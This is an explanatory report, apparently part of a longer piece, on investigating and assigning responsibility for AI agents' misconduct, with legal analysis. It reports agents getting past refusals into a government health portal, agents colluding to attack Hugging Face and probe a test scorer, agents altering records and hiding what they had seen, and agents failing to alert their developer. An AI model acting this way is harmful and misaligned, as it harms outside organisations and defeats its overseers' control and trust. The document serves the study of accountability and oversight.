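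OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs," and four more weeks to report it. The way the company classified such events may explain part of the second delay. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI handled the July attack on Hugging Face as a conventional security incident and disclosed it publicly the next day. But it regarded its agents' activity on a wiki as another example of the misalignment (unintended behaviour by a model) that it had already described in its research. It was still notifying less affected parties later. If OpenAI first saw the Medicare breach as misalignment too, that could explain why nobody contacted Australia sooner.

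OpenAI sent the notice to a government inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. It took another week to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice.

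The government's systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. If a portal deleted its logs after two months, it would have had no entries for that morning by the time OpenAI's email arrived.

### What OpenAI and the government agree on

OpenAI and the government agree that the agent entered the portal without authorisation and reached information the portal did not offer to the public. They also agree that there is no evidence it accessed patients' records. The account of the agent being refused comes from the government. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese says that blocks were "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and that the agent found a way around them. OpenAI told the same publication that its models "took actions we did not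 intend" and that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

The main dispute was whether the agent had also changed anything. Albanese said it had written files to an internal server. In September, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this and that a forensic investigation was still under way.

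In an email to Services Australia that ABC News later obtained, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had been able to "create and read back a small test file on the server." The agent therefore wrote at least one file, but the email doesn't show whether Albanese meant that file or others, or whether both sides meant the same server. Unlike OpenAI's public statement, the email also says that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings.

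Accounts of the agent's visit to the AIHW also differ. Marles said that OpenAI's interactions with the AIHW and two state agencies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the AIHW. Both accounts could be right about what the agent obtained, but an attempt to get non-public data does not fit Marles's description of the interactions as normal.

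The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Developers currently decide for themselves whether to give notice of incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

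OpenAI's email is therefore the most detailed first-hand description of the breach made public so far. Services Australia confirmed that the vulnerability existed, which makes the email more credible but does not independently establish which files the agent read.

None of these accounts covers what happened to the data afterwards, including whether the agent used any of it in an answer, whether anyone read that answer, or whether OpenAI still has a copy. They also do not specify whether the agent was a sub-agent or worked alone. The breach is therefore good evidence that a research agent can get past a refusal, but not that an orchestrator then used what a sub-agent had improperly obtained.

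### The attack on Hugging Face

Much more is known about the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because OpenAI let outsiders examine its agents' messages and transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

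In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been aimed more at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked than at stealing answers.

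These agents formed a team on their own, without a person or an orchestrator setting it up. A delegation token of the kind described earlier would therefore have recorded OpenAI's original assignment to each agent, but not the assignments the agents gave each other.

None of the 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, and only a handful considered doing so, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

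CyberScoop reports that OpenAI dates the earliest relevant activity to 8 May, in a training run two months before the attack. OpenAI writes in its timeline that agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository on 26 June, and that their heavy activity took the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents regained unintended internet access on 8 July. That evening, they started the message board they later used to coordinate the attack.

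### Tracing assignments between agents

Wijk and colleagues worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and written reasoning. By matching messages to transcripts, they could identify which agent had written a message and which others had read it.

Investigators could follow assignments from one agent to the next. An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] gave other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 runs the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received an assignment that came directly or indirectly from this coordinator.

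With a sample of only 30, the share among all the agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The estimate also counts every agent that received an assignment, whether or not the assignment changed what the agent did. The investigators could not test this by rerunning the agents without the message, because after the attack OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names this model as the main driver of the intrusion.

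The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An identifier assigned by the software around each agent would have prevented this mistake, because it would not have depended on what the agent called itself.

### What the evidence left out

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and provided another set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The first search suited a study of the attack itself, but it could miss an agent that had only helped plan it.

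To check how complete the larger collection was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because most transcripts were missing small parts, they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of it. The institute could test its own records the same way, by taking some of the messages its orchestrator received and looking for each one in a sub-agent's transcript.

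The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. They could also confirm one important date, because the transcripts matched Hugging Face's report that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had altered records in what appeared to be small-scale tests. Some agents also avoided answers, or tried to hide that they had seen them, because they wrongly expected a check on their method to disqualify them. The agents' written reasoning helped establish these motives, but it has the weakness of any self-report.

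OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The agreed questions did not cover how far the agents had compromised Hugging Face's security or how well OpenAI had investigated.

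### When AI agents review the evidence

Nobody could have read all of this material in six days. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each one and 65,000 hours for all 1,300, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. Many were several million tokens long.

The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed sub-agents of their own, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of the errors and expect that others remain.

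A less obvious problem was that the reviewing agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another agent suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. But those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's project, so their approval could not make the change permissible.

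GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They tried to check its work by hand, which was difficult because short passages made little sense without the surrounding text.

For a single transcript like C's, the institute could avoid most of these problems by having a person read the relevant part. If it used a model to find that part, it should ask the model for the exact requests and replies as well as a summary, and check the requests and replies against the log kept by the software around C.

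### Looking for incidents that nobody has noticed

Hugging Face's investigators knew that an attack had taken place. Searching past runs for unreported incidents is harder. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) lists the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that it had initially missed. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* covers the companies' revised accounts.

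The first review found three of the four known incidents, and a smaller share of the total if there are others that Anthropic has not yet found. An incident's absence from a company's first disclosure is therefore weak evidence that the incident did not happen.

Such a review is also difficult because misconduct is very rare. If an automatic check wrongly flagged only one proper run in a thousand, a review of this size would produce about 141 false alarms, compared with a handful of genuine incidents. A higher threshold for flagging runs would reduce the false alarms but could miss more of the genuine incidents.

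OpenAI's search is much larger. The company is going through roughly 50 petabytes of data and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. It expects the work to take months, so an organisation that has heard nothing can't yet assume its systems were unaffected.

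### The 55 websites

Outsiders can find some incidents without a developer's help. In late September, the forensics company Asymmetric Security looked for traces of OpenAI's agents in public records. The often-repeated figure of 55 websites comes from the initial findings the company posted on 28 September (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). The 55 included sites run by the FBI, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents collected was public.

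Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) published the company's fuller report, *Rogue Agents Investigation*, on 1 October after 48 hours of work. They found that agents had reached systems that organisations used to test websites before publication, including one at the AIHW. Some of these systems returned data, all of it publicly available as far as the researchers knew. The agents had also looked for exposed files on one site and tried to extract extra records from a US Department of Education database, but the researchers found no evidence that either attempt had succeeded.

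These distinctions matter because readers can mistake a count of 55 websites for a count of 55 break-ins. An agent that downloads a public table from the CDC has done what sub-agent A did. An agent that reaches a public table by an unusual route may have exceeded its scope without obtaining anything the publisher wanted to withhold.

The evidence existed because the agents had worked through public web services that recorded their requests. Some of those records were later erased or inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites*, which relays a Financial Times report, notes that Asymmetric could not tell whether the agents meant to hide anything or were only working within the limits of a test. The article's headline nevertheless presents the missing records as concealment.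 The US Securities and Exchange Commission, another of the 55, said nobody had accessed private information.

Public records also reveal little about the agents' instructions. Majid and colleagues infer from the searches that the agents had research tasks, possibly as part of an evaluation. In one preserved wiki message, from 21 June, an author named ResearchHelperY asked for exact AIHW figures on prescriptions and for ways to retrieve them. The message suggests that agents with similar tasks tried to share answers, and it appeared within three days of the Medicare breach. It doesn't connect any particular agent to that breach, and a request to strangers for help doesn't establish a sub-agent relationship.

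### How the records compare

The amount that investigators could establish about OpenAI's incidents depended mostly on whose records they had.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | The 55 websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public evidence | OpenAI's email and the government's statements | Agents' messages and transcripts | Records of public web services |
| Actor | An internal OpenAI agent, with no published evidence about any orchestrator | About 700 agents, many traceable through their messages | Agents linked to OpenAI, with little evidence about individual runs |
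| Method | Known in outline, and Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability | Known in detail, apart from gaps in the transcripts | Known for some requests, but other records are missing |
| Data taken | Aggregate statistics, file names and parts of program files and settings | Outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation | Mostly public, though sensitive data cannot be ruled out |
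| Later use | Not shown | Agents looked for clues about the scorer and seem to have found few | Not shown for most of the data |

The last row has the least evidence because these investigations started from a breach and mostly worked backwards to its cause. To learn what became of the data, investigators would also have to trace it forwards into the agents' answers and other agents' work. ITPro, citing Reuters, reports that agents edited comments on outside websites to leave data for other agents, so an agent's final answer might show only part of what it passed on.

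OpenAI may be able to fill much of the gap in the Medicare portal case from the agent's transcript, by disclosing what the agent answered and whether the run was for evaluation or training. If it was for training, the answer may have mattered even if no person read it, because a scorer that checked only whether the figure was correct could have rewarded the agent for getting past the portal's refusal. That could have made later versions of the model more likely to do the same.

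## Working out which agent caused the result

Even with complete transcripts, an investigator has to work out which agent's action produced the result. Developers face a similar problem when a team of agents returns a wrong answer, and since 2025 researchers have been trying to automate the search for the mistake. They look only for the causes of failed tasks, but the institute can adapt their definition of a cause.

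### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. To test a step, they imagine replacing the agent's action with a correct one. Everything before that step stays the same, and the later steps adjust. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, step t is decisive when

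Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

Suppose B returned a price index for the wrong country and A misspelled the title of its table. Only correcting the index would fix the report, so B's step is decisive. If the orchestrator had named the wrong country in its instruction, correcting either the instruction or B's search would fix the report. In that case, Zhang, Yin and colleagues choose the earliest decisive step, which is the instruction.

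This definition is hard to apply to real runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that human annotators have no perfect replacement action and cannot regenerate the rest of the run, so they have to judge what would have happened. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses by rerunning the agent with a proposed correction, but notes that a correction can work without being at the earliest cause of the failure.

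### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. One system was built by hand, and an algorithm generated the others. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours in total, and each expert was initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for naming the agent (53.5% correct, compared with about 21% for random guessing), and reading step by step worked best for naming the step (14.2%, compared with about 12%). On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), accuracy at naming the step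 fell almost to zero.

The methods were more useful across many runs. All three correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system made decisive errors most often. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it would be a poor basis for blaming C for a particular result.

### Better scores since 2025

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, replaced most of the human labelling with experiments. For each failed run, a model given the right answer proposed corrections one step at a time, and software reran the later steps until the task succeeded. The researchers also corrupted steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, since the cause of those failures was known. They trained a small model, also called AgenTracer, on more than 2,000 labelled runs. In most comparisons, it identified the step responsible for the failure slightly more accurately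 than the best large model they tested.

General models have since improved a lot. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested current models on part of Who&When by simply asking them. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at naming the step in the generated systems, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best at naming it in the hand-built ones.

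The Who&When logs also show what the agents wrote but not the instructions and context they received, which an investigator would normally want. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of Who&When cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with full records. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, one method's accuracy at identifying the step responsible for the failure fell from 30% to 17%. The institute should therefore keep the messages C received as well as those it sent.

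In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model to combine evidence about each step with evidence about the agent that took it. They report the highest step accuracy in the table below. They tested the model on AgenTracer's data, where AgenTracer itself identified the right step only 22.4% of the time.

| Method | Test cases | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best method for each column | Who&When, average of both parts | 53.5% | 14.2% |
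| AgenTracer | Who&When, generated systems | 63.7–69.6% | 37.3–42.9% |
| AgenTracer | Who&When, hand-built system | 63.8–69.1% | 20.7% |
| Best 2026 model for each column | Part of Who&When, generated systems | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Best 2026 model for each column | Part of Who&When, hand-built system | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Best method in Chen and colleagues' tests | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| ASCon | AgenTracer's data | 81.0% | 63.3% |

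The lower AgenTracer figures are for tests in which the model did not know the right answer to the original task. The 2026 scores for the hand-built system are uncertain because, judging by the percentages, they come from only 28 test cases. A score of 39.3% on 28 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 58%.

High scores can also be misleading because a rule that ignores the content of the log may score well too. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step matched the label in 67 to 96% of failures by customer-service agents. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, mostly because the agent had given up while the task was still achievable. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method improves on the best such rule. By that measure,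 several published systems still have a clear advantage on other data.

The same concern applies to another result from Zheng and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier on a small model's internal activations, and it identified the right step in 47.6% of generated runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method. They conclude that the model contains information that does not appear in its output. That may be true, but because the classifier was trained on labelled runs, it could also have learned patterns in where the labels fall.

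### When there is no failure to find

All these benchmarks start from a task that went wrong. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) gives a formula for failure attribution in which a method names an agent and a step only if the run's outcome is anomalous. If the institute's report is accurate and complete, the method may have no failure to explain, even though C got around a refusal.

Under this test, an agent could even be blamed for behaving properly. Suppose C had reported the refusal and stopped, and the institute had graded the report as a failure because it lacked claim 2. Getting the dose figure by any means would have turned that failure into a success, so C's decision to stop could count as the decisive error unless the test excluded improper replacements.

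The institute can avoid this by counting a run as failed if any agent obtained information improperly. Replacing C's access to the file with an honest report of the refusal would then turn the run from a failure into a success. None of the benchmarks above labels such failures, so their scores do not measure how well a model would find them.

Even with the right outcome, which agent gets the blame depends on how an investigator chooses among several mistakes. Suppose the orchestrator failed to pass on the restriction to published sources, C got around the refusal, and the orchestrator then used the figure without making the check it was supposed to make. If C would have obeyed the restriction, the earliest decisive step behind the intrusion is the orchestrator's instruction. Chen and colleagues use a different rule, which blames an agent that was explicitly responsible for catching a mistake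 and missed it while it was still recoverable. Making the check could not have prevented the intrusion, but it could have kept c out of the report. An investigator should therefore say whether they are asking who caused the intrusion or who caused the figure to be used.

### Degree of responsibility

Testing one cause at a time also fails for claim 1, which has two supports and needs only one of them. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) addresses this by measuring how close each input came to being decisive. An input's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive and scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6.

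For claim 1, c becomes decisive if the institute first removes a, and a becomes decisive if it first removes c. Each therefore needs one other change and scores 1/2. The provenance polynomials give the scores for all three claims:

| Finding | Claim 1 (ab + c) | Claim 2 (bc) | Claim 3 (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (spending) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| b (prices) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| c (doses) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The scores for a claim don't have to add up to 1, so they are not shares. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do add up to 1. An input's Shapley value is the average difference it makes across every order in which the inputs could arrive. For claim 1, c gets 2/3 and a and b get 1/6 each, because c is enough alone while a and b need each other. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates Shapley values for agents' steps by rerunning them and measuring how the outcomes change.

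Both measures depend on the investigator's model of what caused what. If A would not have found the spending table without a footnote in C's file, removing c would also remove a, and c's degree of responsibility for claim 1 would rise from 1/2 to 1.

### Contribution is not fault

A and C supplied findings with the same score for claim 1, although A downloaded a public table and C opened an unpublished file after being refused permission. B's price index scores as high as c for claim 2, and B did nothing wrong either. Every score in the table would be the same if the statistics office had given C permission to open the file.

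Shapley values have the same limitation. They give c a larger share of claim 1 because c is sufficient alone, not because C obtained it improperly. To judge fault, an investigator needs other facts, such as what the agent had permission to do, what it knew, and whether it had a proper alternative.

Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the degree of blame, takes knowledge into account. It is the responsibility an agent could expect to have, given what it believed when it acted. Suppose the orchestrator thought there was a 2% chance that C would get around a refusal. If that led to an intrusion, the orchestrator's responsibility would be 1, because assigning the task was decisive, so its degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If it had thought the chance was 60%, its degree of blame would be 0.6.

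These probabilities are hard to establish for a language model because its written reasoning may not reflect them. A careless orchestrator that never considered the risk would also get a low score. A fairer score would use the probability that a careful orchestrator would have assigned given the same information.

### Charging the sub-agent or the orchestrator

Some proposed systems keep a trust or reliability record for each agent, which an organisation can use to decide how closely to supervise that agent. After an intrusion like C's, the organisation has to decide whose record to mark down.

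C is the obvious agent to hold responsible because it took the action, but there is a good case for holding the orchestrator responsible as well, since it writes the assignments and decides what to do with the results. Lowering only C's score achieves little if the orchestrator started C for a single task and never uses it again. An orchestrator could also keep a clean record while its sub-agents repeatedly broke rules.

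*KYA* ("Know Your Agents"; Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that does this automatically. When a sub-agent triggers a warning signal, for example by using a tool outside its scope, the software tags the signal with the orchestrator's identifier and lowers the orchestrator's trust score. A separate risk score rises if the orchestrator relies on risky sub-agents. The software caps this increase at 25 points out of 100 and is meant to avoid penalising an orchestrator for using sub-agents that have no track record yet.

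Quadri, who works for the company that develops the software, reports that it detected 89% of 1,200 simulated attacks. This is evidence that the software detects problems, but it doesn't show how often lowering trust in an orchestrator was justified.

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a protocol for deciding whether an agent has fulfilled a paid task and who should bear any loss. Before the work starts, the parties sign a description of the task that includes prohibited actions and the evidence they will accept. Afterwards, a set of automatic checks and, where necessary, human reviewers produces a decision with separate entries for whether the task succeeded, whether the agent followed the rules, and who was at fault. C could therefore pass on the first and fail on the second, which a benchmark of task failures cannot express.

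RAILS also keeps a reliability record for each agent across transactions, including past disputes. An investigator could use this record to judge the orchestrator's choice of sub-agent, since choosing C would be harder to excuse if it had already drawn several similar complaints. The protocol's main guarantee is that no significant payment or penalty rests on evidence weaker than the parties agreed to accept, but this does not determine how to divide fault between an orchestrator and a sub-agent. Its authors work for Evolutionairy AI, a company in this field.

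Two cases show where these approaches differ. Suppose first that the orchestrator told C to use only published sources and asked for an acquisition record, and C supplied a convincing forgery. KYA's automatic charge would lower the orchestrator's score even though the orchestrator had taken every reasonable precaution. The lower score might still be useful as a warning that the orchestrator's results were unreliable while it depended on C, but it wouldn't show that the orchestrator was at fault. Under RAILS, the reviewers could assign the fault to C if the portal's log contradicted the forgery. If they had only C's account, they might reach the wrong decision or have too little acceptable evidence to penalise anyone.

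Suppose the orchestrator knew that nobody had published the number of doses, but told C to keep going until it could return the figure. Charging only C would miss the main problem, which is that the orchestrator assigned a task C could complete only by improper means. KYA's charge would fall on the orchestrator, which bears much of the fault. RAILS could reach the same result if its reviewers examined the assignment as well as C's conduct, and the signed task description would be good evidence of what the orchestrator asked for. C would still bear some of the fault, since it could have reported that the task was impossible.

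An organisation could combine the two approaches by lowering the orchestrator's score immediately and restoring it if a review found that the orchestrator had been careful. RAILS already distinguishes provisional decisions from final ones and allows time for an appeal. The review should also examine who instructed the orchestrator. If an employee had demanded the unpublished figure and the orchestrator had only passed the demand on, lowering the agents' scores would not address the source of the problem.

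## Who is legally responsible for what a sub-agent does

Lowering an agent's trust score doesn't compensate the statistics office. The office can't sue C either, because AI agents are not legal persons and so cannot own money or stand trial. Responsibility for opening the file has to fall on a person or an organisation. This could be the employee who asked the question, the institute that deployed the system, the company that developed the model, or a firm that supplied C.

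In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The case was easy because only one company was involved and nobody disputed what the chatbot had told the passenger.

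### The rules for human subagents

American law already has rules for people who delegate work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes these rules, which were made by judges. Courts don't have to follow the summary but often find it persuasive. Under these rules, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A subagent is a person whom the agent appoints to do part of the work, and the agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

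If the institute hires a consultancy, which hires a freelancer who breaks into the portal, the consultancy is responsible to the institute for the freelancer's conduct. If a research manager at the institute instead gives the job to a junior colleague, the law treats the two as "coagents" because both work for the institute. The manager is not responsible for the colleague's conduct merely because the manager passed on the task. The institute is liable to outsiders for civil wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work, sometimes even if it had forbidden the conduct.

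The law also generally treats a principal as having notice of a fact that its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties, even if the agent never mentioned it. If a human researcher saw the portal's refusal and told no one, the institute would therefore still have notice of it. There is an exception for agents who act against the principal's interests, but a researcher who breaks in to finish the institute's report is trying to serve the institute.

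### Whether the rules carry over to software

They don't carry over directly, because under the Restatement a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, and if it malfunctions, that person faces the same consequences as with any other instrument. The orchestrator therefore can't be C's "appointing agent" in law. A delegation token might list the institute, the orchestrator and C, but if the institute runs both agents, a court would treat the institute as the only party.

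Legal scholars still find the comparison useful. *Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) uses the principal-agent relationship to look for gaps in liability, and argues that developers should design systems so that others can trace and attribute what the agents did. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on software that makes opaque decisions at great speed and scale. Unlike an employee, C does not risk dismissal if it gets around a refusal.

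Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that much of the law depends on what a person intended, so a company might escape liability by replacing an employee with software that has no intentions. They would hold the people behind the software to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability (liability without fault). Alternatively, the law could presume that the software intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

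Knowledge is harder to attribute than responsibility. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side knew of the mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known, which made sense because the program always responded to the same input in the same way. A court applying that test to C would probably find no knowledge, because nobody who built the system knew that this portal would refuse this request.

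A court could instead treat the institute as knowing everything in C's transcript. That would stop organisations from avoiding knowledge by delegating to software, but it would also treat a large developer as knowing the contents of billions of runs that nobody has read. It seems fairer to ask what a reasonable check would have revealed. An alert whenever an agent continues after a refusal is simple enough that a court could reasonably expect the institute to have one.

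### Unauthorised access and intention

The most obvious claim against whoever is responsible for C is unauthorised access to a computer. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out what a private claimant has to show:

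- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer
- it did so without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation
- it thereby obtained information from a protected computer
- the claimant lost at least $5,000 within a year.

The first requirement is the difficult one. C's transcript might include a line such as "the portal refused, so try another route", which would look like clear evidence of intent if a person had written it. But Reid and colleagues explain that when they describe agents as planning or pursuing objectives, they mean only patterns of behaviour, not intent. The employee who asked for a report from published sources did not intend C to open the file either.

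The basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised, and Australia's offence of accessing restricted data requires both intention and knowledge.

Intention is easier to prove if a person wanted the intrusion. An employee who told C to get the unpublished figure by any means, knowing this would involve an intrusion, would be using C as an instrument. Criminal law has long covered people who commit crimes through somebody or something that cannot itself be guilty.

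### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The leading case so far is about an agent that had its user's permission but not the website's. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop.

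She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The court held that the company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had consented.

At the Ninth Circuit's hearing in June, Stockopedia reports, one judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, and another suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity". On 4 August the court lifted the order. It held that the Comet assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

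The way Comet works was important to that conclusion. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon from there. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The court found that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's servers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

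The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether users' AI agents may access online platforms. The ruling is also narrow, as the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman points out that a software provider could still become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to help its users, although nobody knows how much help is enough.

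The litigation has continued since then:

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit leaves its ruling in place |
| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint |
| 20 November | The trial judge indicates that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable |
| By 1 December | The judge dismisses part of the amended complaint, but allows claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed |

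MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) covers the September ruling. Eslinger reports the two later developments in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026) and *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). The last decision shows that a company's position can differ between versions of the same product. A claim about employees also avoids part of the August ruling, because employees, as people, can access a website intentionally.

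C differs from Comet in two ways that could matter. C's requests come from a server run by the institute or its supplier, so whoever runs that server looks more like the party that accessed the portal. Also, Comet's customers asked it to shop at Amazon, but nobody asked C to open an unpublished file. If C is only a tool, the institute may have accessed the portal through it, but it would be odd to call that access intentional when the institute had told C not to do it. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide that point.

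### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, limits the defences available when a claimant alleges that artificial intelligence caused harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 covers the whole chain of companies, so neither a model developer nor a deployer could blame the model. But the institute could still defend itself with evidence that C's action was unforeseeable, that it did not cause the loss, or that another company was more at fault. AB 316 also doesn't create a new right to sue. If a claim requires intention, the statistics office still has to prove it, and the institute can deny that anyone intended the access without arguing that C was to blame.

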